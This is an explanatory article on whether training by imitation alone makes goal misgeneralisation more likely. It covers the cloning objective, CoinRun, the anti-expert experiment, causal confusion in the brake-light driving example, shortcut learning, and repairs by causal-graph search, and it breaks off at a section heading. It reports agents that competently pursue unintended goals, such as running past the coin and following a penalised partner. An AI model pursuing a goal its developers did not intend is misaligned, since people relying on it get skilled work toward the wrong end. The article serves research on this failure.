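# Behavioural cloning and spurious features: does training by imitation alone make wrong goals more likely?

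## What are behavioural cloning, reward modelling and goal failure?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying a demonstrator. The demonstrator, usually a person, performs the task many times. The developer records what the demonstrator observed and did at each step, then trains a neural network to predict the action from the observation. When the network is used, it takes the actions it predicts. Engineers have applied the method to cars, robots and video games, and chatbot developers use it to turn a network that continues any text into one that answers questions.

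Such a network can predict the demonstrator well by relying on something that merely accompanied the right behaviour, and then go wrong when the two no longer occur together. A stronger claim, which builds on this weakness, is that a system trained by imitation alone is more likely than one trained on a reward to competently pursue the wrong goal. In one version of the claim, the risk is 1.5 times as high.

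### The cloning objective

Write $o$ for an observation and $a$ for the action the demonstrator took on seeing it. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Given $N$ recorded pairs, behavioural cloning looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i),$$

which is the average log-probability of the demonstrator's action given the observation. A policy that gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that pair. At a probability of 0.5 it scores −0.7, and at 0.01 it scores −4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

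The formula includes nothing else, so it doesn't account for whether the car stayed on the road or why the driver braked. The demonstrator's skill affects the network only through the choice of data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a language model on example responses, has the same objective. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, SFT maximises

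$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the examples. Here the observation is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and whoever wrote the response is the demonstrator. SFT does differ from cloning a driver in its starting point. The language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text before it meets its first demonstration, and that may affect which features it uses.

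### Reward modelling

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers train a reward model on human judgements.

They do this in two steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred output the higher score. Then the policy produces new outputs, and RL adjusts the policy to raise the scores the reward model gives them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) sketch this procedure for a hypothetical coding assistant. Programmers compare two proposed changes to a codebase, the developer trains a reward model on their comparisons,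 and RL fine-tunes the assistant against it.

A cloned policy learns what the demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator reached, while an RL policy learns how well its own attempts worked, including bad ones that no competent demonstrator would have made.

Developers of current frontier models use both behavioural cloning and reward modelling. They typically train a network to predict text, fine-tune it on example responses, and then apply RL, using reward models for some tasks and automatic checks for others, such as mathematics and code. Training by imitation alone is therefore a limiting case. A small model comes close to it if its developer fine-tunes it on a larger model's answers without applying RL afterwards.

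### Spurious features and distribution shift

A spurious feature predicts the right action in the training data but is not what makes the action right. Image classification provides a simple example that is relevant here because training a classifier on human labels uses the behavioural cloning objective, with labels in place of actions. Shah and colleagues retell the case of a skin lesion classifier whose developers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph had a ruler in it, even though rulers do not make lesions malignant.

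The feature does no harm as long as it coincides with the right answer. It can do harm under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those met in training. Shah and colleagues describe the general problem with two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that perform equally well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Because their training scores are the same, which one the network ends up with depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some solutions before others, and on chance, such as the random weights it started from.

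A policy has a capability failure if it behaves incompetently or incoherently after a distribution shift. It has a goal failure, which the literature calls goal misgeneralisation, if it competently pursues an unintended goal. Capability failures mostly cause accidents, but goal failures can lead to far worse outcomes because the policy applies its skill to the wrong goal.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. An attempt ends if the character hits an obstacle or runs past 1,000 time steps. The agent earns a reward only by getting the coin.

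In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by RL on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

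They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the shares as 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 per cent. For each agent, they counted how often it missed the coin but still reached the end. Randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels made this much less frequent, and randomising it in more levels reduced it further.

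These counts need a baseline, since an agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accident rate by treating the coin as invisible. Even the agent that had never seen a displaced coin missed it less often than this baseline implied, which suggests that the coin had some small effect on the agent. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment on 50,000 test levels with a different baseline. Their standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a scripted policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the gap comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

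Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another RL algorithm and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. When they scattered the training coins over the last fifth of the level, the resulting agent found coins anywhere. On balance, the evidence suggests that the coin had almost no effect on the original agent's behaviour, and that a little variety in training fixes this.

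Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to run to the end wall or to keep moving right, since the two look the same in an ordinary level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it, which is consistent with having learned to keep moving right. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong target. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

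The same game can produce a capability failure. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the image's contrast, which corrupts the agent's observations so that it can no longer play competently.

Describing "move right" as a goal may seem to read too much into a network. To make the idea testable, the paper compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run:

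$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The quantity on the left is the probability of the run if the policy is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over the possible rewards. The quantity on the right is the probability of the run if the policy is a "device", a fixed table $d$ of responses with no aim, averaged over the possible tables. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward or table was beforehand. A policy undergoes goal failure if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

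Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid with scripted runs. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that runs heading straight for the goal's old position were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for runs that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised path. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun rests on observed behaviour and tests like the one with the wall.

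### The anti-expert

The second experiment is easy to misread because its agent learned to imitate but was not trained by imitation. Shah and colleagues used an existing agent that moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles. It has to visit a set of coloured spheres in an order that changes at random each episode. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has just received.

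During training, the landscape sometimes contained a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and dropped out at some point. The agent was also trained to predict the bot's relative position, but its reward depended only on its own visits, not on following the bot. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order, and continue alone.

For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order and stayed for the whole episode. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before but collecting repeated negative rewards, and scored far lower than a policy that moved at random. The agent could observe each penalty, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. The intended behaviour was to stop following the partner after the first penalties and explore.

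When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, and it is less harmful than a goal failure. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert leads to a heavily negative total.

Shah and colleagues found this case in an agent that others had trained for a different purpose, whereas the CoinRun test was built to produce a failure. They also offer a broader definition of goal failure, which does not depend on RL and so applies equally to cloned policies. A model has a goal failure if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task. This definition is also stricter than the one Langosco and colleagues use, because a model that has lost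 the ability to do the intended task counts as a capability failure, however purposeful its behaviour looks.

### What the experiments imply for cloning

Both agents learned by RL from a correct reward, given for collecting the coin in one case and for visiting the right spheres in the other. A later RL paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), reports policies that remained capable enough to pursue a proxy goal when it differed from the true one, even though the proxy was not part of their training. The best-known demonstrations of goal failure therefore come from RL. They show that the failure exists, but they give no reason to think cloning is more prone to it.

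One case in Shah and colleagues' collection involves no RL. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of an expression's two unknowns and then evaluates it. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher first asked what 6 was. This resembles a cloning failure, since the model copied a pattern that every example happened to share. But the examples were in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights, so the case is at most analogous to SFT.

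The claim that cloning is worse therefore needs separate evidence. The strongest simple form of the argument for it is that demonstrations show what was done but not why, so several goals fit them equally well. On this argument, a learner that sees only demonstrations cannot tell those goals apart.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. It then searches for weights that give Alice's choices the highest scores. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2. The table applies both sets of weights to the two choices the assistant learned from.

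| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: booked | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: booked | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

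Both sets of weights predict Alice's past bookings perfectly, because she always chose the non-stop flight and it always happened to leave at night. Suppose the airline then offers two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at 9. Alice's weights score them −4 and −12, and the learned weights score them 4 and 11. The assistant books the more expensive night flight because it scores higher under the learned weights, although Alice's weights favour the day flight.

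This is essentially behavioural cloning, as the assistant fits a policy to recorded actions, though it uses accuracy instead of log-probability. Shah and colleagues describe the weights as a learned reward, however, and inferring a person's reward from behaviour is just as ambiguous. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that attempts this, call the problem unidentifiability. Langosco and colleagues compare it to their own results in CoinRun, where more than one reward function also fitted everything the agent met in training.

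That parallel weakens the argument as a case against cloning in particular, because rewards also leave several goals open if the training situations never separate them. The claim also requires that demonstrations leave more goals open than rewards do, or that cloned networks more often learn a bad one. This premise is somewhat plausible. An RL agent that tries a wrong goal can discover that it earns no reward, whereas a competent demonstrator never tries it, so the demonstrations don't show what would have happened.

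But even a reward that contains the needed information may not be enough. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a small grid earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields for protection, but was never rewarded for doing so. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, where it often destroyed all the monsters early. With no monsters left, it kept gathering shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes.

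None of these experiments gives a failure rate that can be compared with one for cloning. Relative risk is the probability of a failure under one training method divided by its probability under another, and estimating either probability requires a fair sample of tasks. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show goal failure, and that the examples therefore give little information about how likely it is in practice.

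## How does a cloned policy come to rely on the wrong feature?

If cloning carries a risk of its own, the cause should be something that happens in cloning and not in RL. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the usual candidate with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other gets the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake only when the light is on. The extra information makes its driving worse because the network treats an effect of braking as the cause.

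### How past actions leave traces in the observation

Write $X^t$ for the observation at time $t$, made up of separate features $X_1^t, X_2^t, \dots$, and $A^t$ for the expert's action. Some of the features influence the action, and de Haan and colleagues call these causes. They call the rest nuisance variables. Their causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It also has a node for the recent past, $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, which has an arrow to every feature of the present observation. Only the causes have an arrow to $A^t$. For the car, the part of the graph that matters is

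$$X^t_{\text{light}}\leftarrow A^{t-1}\leftarrow X^{t-1}_{\text{road}}\rightarrow X^t_{\text{road}}\rightarrow A^t.$$

When a driver brakes for a pedestrian in the road, the braking switches on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the continued braking therefore tend to occur together, although the light does not cause the driver to brake.

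A feature can improve a policy's score on the cloning objective whether it causes the expert's action or is merely correlated with it, because the objective does not depend on the direction of causation.

Developers normally test a network on recordings kept out of training. That test can't expose the problem, because the same expert also drove in those recordings and the light still followed the expert's braking. The correlation breaks only when the policy takes over, because the light then shows what the policy did a moment ago and is no longer evidence of whether the expert would brake now.

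### The brake light in numbers

In an invented example, an expert drives for 1,000 frames and brakes in 10 episodes of 20 frames each. An indicator light shows whether the expert braked in the previous frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong in the first frame of each episode, because the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, because the light is still on. It therefore makes 20 errors (2 per cent). A policy that relies on a noisy pedestrian detector instead is wrong in 50 frames (5 per cent).

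The policy that uses the light also scores better on the cloning objective. If each policy assigns probabilities that match the frequencies in the recordings, and the detector's errors are half misses and half false alarms, the policy that uses the light scores −0.093 and the one that uses the detector scores −0.187, where higher is better. Held-out recordings would give about the same result.

A network can use both features, but in this case that doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each combination would occur if the detector's errors were unrelated to the light, with frame counts rounded to whole numbers.

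| Light | Detector | Frames | Expert brakes | More frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | pedestrian | 167 | 166 | brake |
| on | nothing | 33 | 24 | brake |
| off | pedestrian | 33 | 9 | don't brake |
| off | nothing | 767 | 1 | don't brake |

In every row, the expert's more frequent action is the one the light indicates. When the light is off and the detector reports a pedestrian, the report is usually a false alarm, so the expert usually doesn't brake. A policy that takes the more probable action will therefore behave exactly as it would without the detector.

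On the road, the light is off at first. When a pedestrian appears, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off. The policy doesn't brake in any of the 10 episodes. A policy that used only the detector would have made more errors on the recordings, but it would have braked in every episode unless the detector's 25 misses included all 20 frames of one episode.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this comparison into a general condition. They call a policy that repeats the expert's previous actions a copycat, and the frames that it predicts badly changepoints. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of changepoints in the demonstrations, and let $E$ be the training error of the policy that would earn the most reward in use. If the copycat's error is 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere, cloning favours the copycat over that policy whenever

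$$E>\epsilon_{CP}.$$

The example meets this condition, since 5 per cent exceeds 2 per cent. The condition is easier to meet when the expert's actions change rarely, or when complex images or noisy demonstrations make a good policy harder to fit. Wen and colleagues give their own example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert's action changes only once, when the light turns green, so the copycat makes a single error in the recording but never moves on the road. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might beat the copycat on both training error and reward.

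### Predicting and intervening

The notation of causal inference makes the mistake precise. The expression $p(A\mid X)$ is the probability of an action $A$ among the moments when the observation happened to be $X$, while $p(A\mid do(X))$ is its probability if someone sets the observation to $X$, overriding whatever would normally have produced it. In the graph, $do(X)$ deletes the arrows into $X$ and leaves the others in place.

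In the invented recordings, the expert brakes in 190 of the 200 frames with the light on and in 10 of the 800 with it off, so $p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$ is 0.95 and $p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light off})$ is 0.0125. If a mechanic switched the light on and off at random while the expert drove, the expert would ignore it and still brake in a fifth of the frames. Both $p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))$ and $p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light off}))$ are therefore 0.2, and the light would no longer predict braking.

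De Haan and colleagues treat a shift in the observations as an intervention of this kind, so a policy that matches the expert's $p(A\mid do(X))$ will withstand the shift. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can match this distribution for every $X$ only if it has the correct causal graph. This is because once the arrows into $X$ are gone, only features with an arrow to the action still carry information about it. A learner that matches all the expert's interventional probabilities must therefore identify those features correctly.

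In general, recordings alone don't determine the graph, because different graphs can produce the same recordings. Statistical tests sometimes help, and the natural one here is whether a feature gives any information about the action beyond what the recent past, $Z^t$, already gives. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, after adding the previous action to the observation. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. With $Z^t$ known, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would suggest that none of the three was a cause. The test fails because the simulator computes the car's present state from its previous state and action, so the present state adds no information to them. Many realistic tasks are at least partly deterministic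 in this way.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. It argues that next-token training produces the same gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, whether a model learns $P(Y\mid X)$ or $P(Y\mid do(X))$. If so, training could not move the model from one to the other.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that the problem isn't really causal. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the past affects the expert's action only through the present observation. If the policy observes everything the expert responds to, then $p(A\mid X)=p(A\mid do(X))$ for the observation as a whole. Cloning would then recover the expert's behaviour if the policy had unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and its network could represent the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the problem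 to limited data or a network that can't fit the expert, and they describe the result as a shift in inputs caused by the policy's own actions.

The objection is correct within its scope and consistent with the brake-light example. In that example, the two probabilities differ for the light alone, but they would not differ for the light together with a perfect view of the road, because the expert always brakes for a real pedestrian whatever the light shows. The network fails because its view is noisy and only 10 frames show the informative combination, a pedestrian ahead with the light off. If that combination never occurred, even unlimited recordings from the same expert wouldn't help.

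Spencer and colleagues also accept that a cause hidden from the policy would make cloning fail however much data it had. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the road hazard in the brake-light case as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. That model is right only if the camera can't see the hazard. Better data coverage can fix a problem caused by a rare combination, but it can't reveal a hazard that the camera never records.

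### Why networks pick up some features and not others

The example assumed that the network had only a noisy pedestrian detector. A person can see the pedestrian in the image, so the network could in principle learn an accurate detector. Research on image classifiers helps explain why it might not.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke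 the link between location and shape. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The network's design therefore helps determine which feature it uses.

One influence is how simple a feature is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; a different group from the one behind *Goal Misgeneralization*) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes with it. They built artificial datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones across the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the complex ones had no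 effect. The network relied only on the simple feature even when noise capped that feature's accuracy at 95 per cent and the complex features still allowed 100 per cent. These are extreme results from datasets designed to isolate the effect, and the researchers only conjecture that it holds more widely.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation based on learning speed. When a network chooses between two actions, a training example pushes on its output with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives to the right action. A network that has learned nothing gives each action a probability of 0.5, so the push is 0.5. In the brake-light example, a network that has learned to use the light gives braking a probability of 0.95 when the light is on, so the push from each of the 190 braking frames with the light on falls to 0.05, a tenth of its original strength.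 Those frames contain most of the examples from which the network could learn to recognise a pedestrian. The paper proves, for a simplified model with two linked features, that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's response to the other.

The feature that a network learns first therefore has a lasting advantage. Again for a simplified model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns a spurious feature faster than the genuine one early in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcuts were easier to learn when they correlated more strongly with the label. A brake light that matches the expert's action in 98 per cent of frames would have this advantage.

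A network's reliance on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how accurately the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease of extraction availability. The study compared each network's reliance on a shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, since even an optimal classifier makes some use of an imperfect feature. In one experiment, the genuine feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In images, making a coloured shape cover more pixels had a similar effect. A dashboard light covers few pixels, which makes it less available by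 this measure, but it always has the same position and appearance, whereas pedestrians vary.

An accurate alternative doesn't necessarily remove the temptation. This exposes a gap in an otherwise useful formal definition from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). There, a feature is spurious if it adds information about the label to what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in use:

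$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{(training)},\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{(use)}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and a stroke through it means "is not independent of". The brake light counts as spurious under this definition only if the detector is noisy, because with a perfect detector the light would add nothing even in training. Yet *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds that networks can depend on a shortcut even when the genuine feature predicts every label. It attributes this to the tendency of standard training to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest examples. It proves that this tendency can make linear models rely more on the shortcut than on the genuine feature.

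### Whether more data helps

A developer might hope that a larger dataset would settle the matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of when it would. They model a network as if it were looking for the shortest way to encode the training labels. The encoding has two parts, a description of the rule and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

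$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\,d(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the description of rule $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $d(p)$ is the average cost of the corrections per example. A simple shortcut has a small $L$, so it wins when $N$ is small. If the robust rule has a smaller $d$, it overtakes the shortcut at

$$N^*=\frac{L(p_{\text{robust}})-L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{d(p_{\text{shortcut}})-d(p_{\text{robust}})}.$$

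In the brake light example, that condition fails. The light's correction cost is 0.093 per frame and the noisy detector's is 0.187, so every additional frame increases the light's advantage. Suppose instead that the network could learn a detector that was wrong in only 1 per cent of frames. Its correction cost would be about 0.054 per frame, about 0.04 less than the light's. If that detector took 400 more units to describe, its total cost would fall below the light's after about 10,000 frames.

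Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or larger than five. The digit's shape was the genuine feature, and its colour was an easy shortcut. Each image also carried a watermark. The watermarks came in many patterns, and in one set of experiments they predicted the label very well. The researchers predicted how much data a network would need to change features, and their predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.976. More data moved networks from colour to shape. When the watermarks were predictive, however, more data eventually moved networks from shape to the watermarks, which would fail in a new setting. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but real networks blend features, so the observed changes were gradual.

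The theory also suggests why pretraining might protect a language model from relying on spurious features during SFT. A model that has already learned a complex feature incurs a smaller penalty for using it, so training can favour the robust rule with fewer examples. Marty and colleagues propose this implication but did not test it.

Researchers disagree about how far design can remove the bias. Hermann and colleagues conclude from analysing simplified networks that nonlinear architectures inevitably produce a bias towards available features. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside a network, and could steer the network towards either half of a two-part image. It argues that the training algorithm does not inevitably produce simplicity bias, although the new functions did not eliminate shortcut learning. Both findings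 can hold if every architecture makes some features easier to learn than others, but the designer has some influence over which ones.

### When the mechanism does no harm

The failure occurs only if the policy can observe a nuisance variable. In de Haan and colleagues' example, blacking out the dashboard removes that variable. Removing the variable is harder when the policy needs a sequence of images, for instance to judge speed, because the same sequence shows what the car has just done. Wen and colleagues note that imitators commonly recover past actions from such sequences even when those actions are not an input.

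Changing the demonstrations can also break the correlation. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to have a white background. When tested with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, making that book fall, and succeeded in only 44 per cent of attempts. After the researchers identified the demonstrations driving the failures and rebalanced the dataset, the success rate rose to 84 per cent.

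Existing recordings can sometimes be rebalanced without collecting new ones. Wen and colleagues do this by giving more weight to the frames that a copycat predicts badly. In the brake-light example, quadrupling the weight of the 20 frames where braking starts or stops would raise the number of weighted errors from copying the light from 20 to 80. The detector's weighted errors would rise only from 50 to about 55, because few of its errors fall on those frames. The best prediction in every row of the table would then follow the detector.

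Finally, the correlation may continue to hold. For example, a system might only forecast whether a human driver is about to brake, while the human keeps driving. The light still shows the human's last action, so a forecaster that copies it remains wrong in just 2 per cent of frames. The same network with the same weights would be dangerous if it drove the car.

### What is peculiar to imitation

Most of the mechanism is common to supervised learning in general. Any classifier can gain from using a feature that merely accompanies the label, and test data from the same source won't reveal the problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that, if a task has a core feature, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some related shortcut feature. Because this result applies to almost every model in use, it can't be used to distinguish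 cloning from other methods, and it doesn't show how much harm the shortcut does.

In the 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and give two reasons why the problem is worse in imitation. First, actions affect later observations, so acting creates new nuisance variables such as the brake light. Second, the policy replaces the expert in deployment, so a shift occurs even if the roads, weather and pedestrians stay the same. For an image classifier, a shift normally occurs only when something outside the classifier changes. The policy's errors can also accumulate as it moves into situations the expert never reached.

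Some spurious features in demonstrations have nothing to do with past actions. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the robot may learn to reach beside the bowl, and it will fail when someone removes the bowl. The paper attributes this error to the ambiguity of demonstrations, and its method lets teachers mark the relevant objects and describe them in words. But a classifier trained on photographs of the same kitchen could make the same mistake, and so could an RL agent if the bowl stood beside the cup throughout its training.

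An RL agent is less likely to learn to copy its own last action, because if it did so while learning to drive, it would fail to brake during training and lose reward. RL would therefore tend to expose the failure most specific to cloning early. However, a car that never moves off from the traffic lights looks more like a capability failure than a goal failure, since it doesn't skilfully pursue anything. The robot that reaches accurately for the place beside the bowl is closer to a goal failure, and the CoinRun agent made the same kind of mistake under RL.

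## What have experiments in games, driving and robotics shown?

De Haan and colleagues tested whether cloned policies exploit traces of past actions by adding the previous action to what the policy observed in five standard control tasks. In MountainCar, and in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, the previous action was an extra input number. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small white number in the corner of the screen. The network had no information about which input or pixels carried it.

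For comparison, they trained policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but replaced the previous action with random noise or left the game screen unchanged. The demonstrators were policies trained on each task with RL.

All the cloned policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. Their performance differed only when they were run, because the planted number then showed the policy's own last action. Policies trained without the planted number earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower loss on held-out recordings but earned less reward in play, so a developer choosing by held-out loss would have picked the worse policy.

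Pong's scoreboard suggests that ordinary observations can mislead a cloned policy in the same way as a planted number. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that a policy cloned from unmodified Pong images did badly whether or not the researchers hid the score during testing. A policy cloned from images with the score hidden coped with both kinds of image, so removing information helped, as it did with the blacked-out dashboard.

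### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues then tried to repair the policies by finding out which features the expert had responded to. If an observation has $n$ separate features, each may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. The compressed Pong images had 30 features, which allows about a billion graphs. Training a policy for each was out of the question, so the researchers trained one network to stand in for all of them:

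$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]).$$

Here $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each feature, and $X\odot G$ is the observation with every feature marked zero blanked out. During training, $G$ changed at random, so the network learned to predict the expert's action from whichever features remained visible. Fixing $G$ after training selects one candidate policy.

The researchers had two ways to choose among the candidates, one of which used trial runs. They ran the policy with some choice of $G$ for a whole episode, recorded the total reward, and used linear regression to estimate how much each feature helped or hurt. In later runs, they favoured the features estimated to help more. The regression makes the search feasible because it estimates 30 weights instead of scoring a billion graphs separately, though it assumes that the features' contributions add up.

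The other way was to collect situations from the candidates' runs, pick those where the candidates disagreed most, and ask the expert what to do in them. In the brake-light example, a policy that ignores the light and one that ignores pedestrians would disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. A single answer from the expert there would count heavily against the policy that ignores pedestrians.

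In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct causes, and after tens of episodes the repaired policies performed nearly as well as policies that had never seen the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired policies matched a policy trained on the same compressed images without the planted number, and in Enduro they improved on the confused policy. To check which features the search had rejected in Pong, the researchers gave those features random values and redrew the screen. The planted digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

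De Haan and colleagues recovered part of the lost reward in MountainCar and Hopper by querying the expert. DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of queries to earn similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. They report that their own method needed orders of magnitude fewer. It can work with fewer answers because it uses them only to choose among policies it has already trained, whereas DAgger uses them as new training data.

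Querying the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. The search also needs features that are already separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165, and the reward after 30 trial episodes fell from −137 to −145. The more successful version also uses a reward, even if only one total per run, so it is no longer training by imitation alone.

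### Driving with and without a history

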